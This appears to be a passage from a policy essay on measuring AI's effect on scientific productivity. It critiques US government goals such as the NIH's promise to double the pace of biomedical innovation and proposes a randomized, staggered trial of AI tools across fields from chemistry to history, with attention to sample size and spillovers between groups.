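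The White House's *A New Golden Age*, a report on the future of American science, proposes as its "simple measure of success" that researchers can look back in ten years and say they are pursuing vital questions that were out of reach before. This requires no counting, and it could capture gains that a speed measure misses, such as newly possible experiments. But it relies on researchers remembering a decade accurately, and METR's programmers couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down even in tasks they had just finished.

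### Doubling the pace of medicine

The NIH promises on its *Bio Genesis Mission* page to double the pace of biomedical innovation, "from discovery to health impact", within five to ten years. This goal is clearer than the national one because it specifies where the process starts and ends, but it has no metric or baseline.

Doubling the pace could mean halving the time each discovery takes to reach patients, or bringing twice as many discoveries to patients each year. As the example of drug approvals showed, shorter development times alone raise the yearly number of new drugs only temporarily, so the NIH could halve the time without permanently doubling the yearly number.

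A review after five years would also have hardly any completed cases that began under the programme. If the process takes about 20 years, as the summit's participants estimated for research in general, even halving it would mean that a discovery from 2026 reached patients in 2036.

The few early cases could also be misleading. Suppose discoveries take from 5 to 35 years to reach patients, with an average of 20, and AI does not change this. Of the discoveries made from 2026 onwards, those that reach patients by 2036 must have taken ten years or less. They would have taken less than seven years on average, so the pace would seem to have roughly tripled. A fair test would compare the share of all 2026 discoveries that reached patients within ten years with the same share for 2010 discoveries. The NIH would need to choose the 2026 discoveries now, before anyone knows which ones succeed.

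### A trial across fields

A randomized trial could compare fields more directly. Research groups in fields such as chemistry, mathematics, sociology and history would all start new projects on the same day. Within each field, a third of the groups, chosen at random, would get a package of AI tools and training immediately, a third after one year and a third after two.

Everyone would get the package eventually, and the waiting groups would keep a fixed set of ordinary tools, so fewer people should refuse to join than in METR's second trial. The trial would measure the gain from the new package over those tools. Each year's package could contain the latest models, as long as every field got the same one. The analysts should compare each wave only with groups that are still waiting, because groups that already have the package may still be getting better at using it.

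Before the study starts, experts in each field would choose the outcomes to measure and list them in a public registry. Chemists might choose compounds whose structures other laboratories have confirmed, while historians might choose the accuracy of a new edition and the quality of each group's best article. Panels from the same field, with members from different schools of thought, would judge the work without knowing who had used the package. The groups would also list everything they produced, including reports, datasets and book chapters, which would show how much the usual databases miss. Usage logs would show whether a field gained little because AI didn't help or because people didn't use it.

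The panels' scores can't be compared directly, because a 7 out of 10 in chemistry has no fixed relation to a 7 in history. But the analysts could convert them into time:

gain = months the waiting groups need to reach a given standard / months the groups with the package need

If chemists with the package get as far in 12 months as the waiting chemists do in 18, their gain is 1.5. If historians with the package get as far in 12 months as the waiting historians do in 15, their gain is 1.25. Comparing these gains doesn't require deciding how many compounds are worth one history book. METR used the same idea to compare Claude Fable 5 with an older model.

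The last wave of groups waits two years for the package, so comparing their work with what other groups achieve with it in 12 months can't show more than a twofold gain. To measure larger gains, the panels could look at what the groups with the package achieved in six months. The method would work less well for history books, which often take longer to write than the whole trial lasts, so historians would have to judge chapters or articles instead.

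Such a trial would need to be large. Chance affects the measured gain in each field, so the difference between two fields' gains is less certain than either gain. If 50 groups are enough to detect a gain of 40% within one field, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between two fields with the same confidence would require about 400 groups in each. A trial with 50 groups in each of four fields could therefore show that AI helps in all of them but be too small to rank them.

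Groups can also affect each other. If chemists with AI design more experiments and book more time on shared instruments, the chemists still waiting for AI will fall behind, and the measured gain will be larger than the field's actual gain. To detect this, the organizers could give the package to 20% of groups in some regions and 80% in others, choosing the regions at random. If waiting groups do worse in the 80% regions than in the 20% regions, some of the apparent gain comes from slowing them down.

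Asking researchers what AI is worth to them would be an easier way to get a common unit. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) develops a method that uses what researchers would pay for resources to estimate how productive they believe they are, even when nobody can observe their output. Historians and chemists could similarly say what share of their budget they would give up to keep their AI tools. This would work in fields where output is hard to count, but it would measure researchers' beliefs about AI, which can be badly wrong.

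The US government may soon have offices that could run a proper trial. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends units for metascience, the scientific study of how research works. The NIH plans to open its first such office, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). FAS has proposed that one agency test new ways of awarding grants, and it warns against pressing ahead without testing the benefits of AI. The Genesis Mission could also contribute by assigning early access to its platform by lottery wherever demand exceeds supply.

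A trial limited to the mission's own projects would probably overstate how much AI helps science in general, because the executive order told officials to pick challenges the mission could potentially address. It would also leave out most of the fields where output is hardest to count. Some summit participants wanted the department to work with universities on social science and the humanities too, but a trial that included historians would probably need money from other funders.
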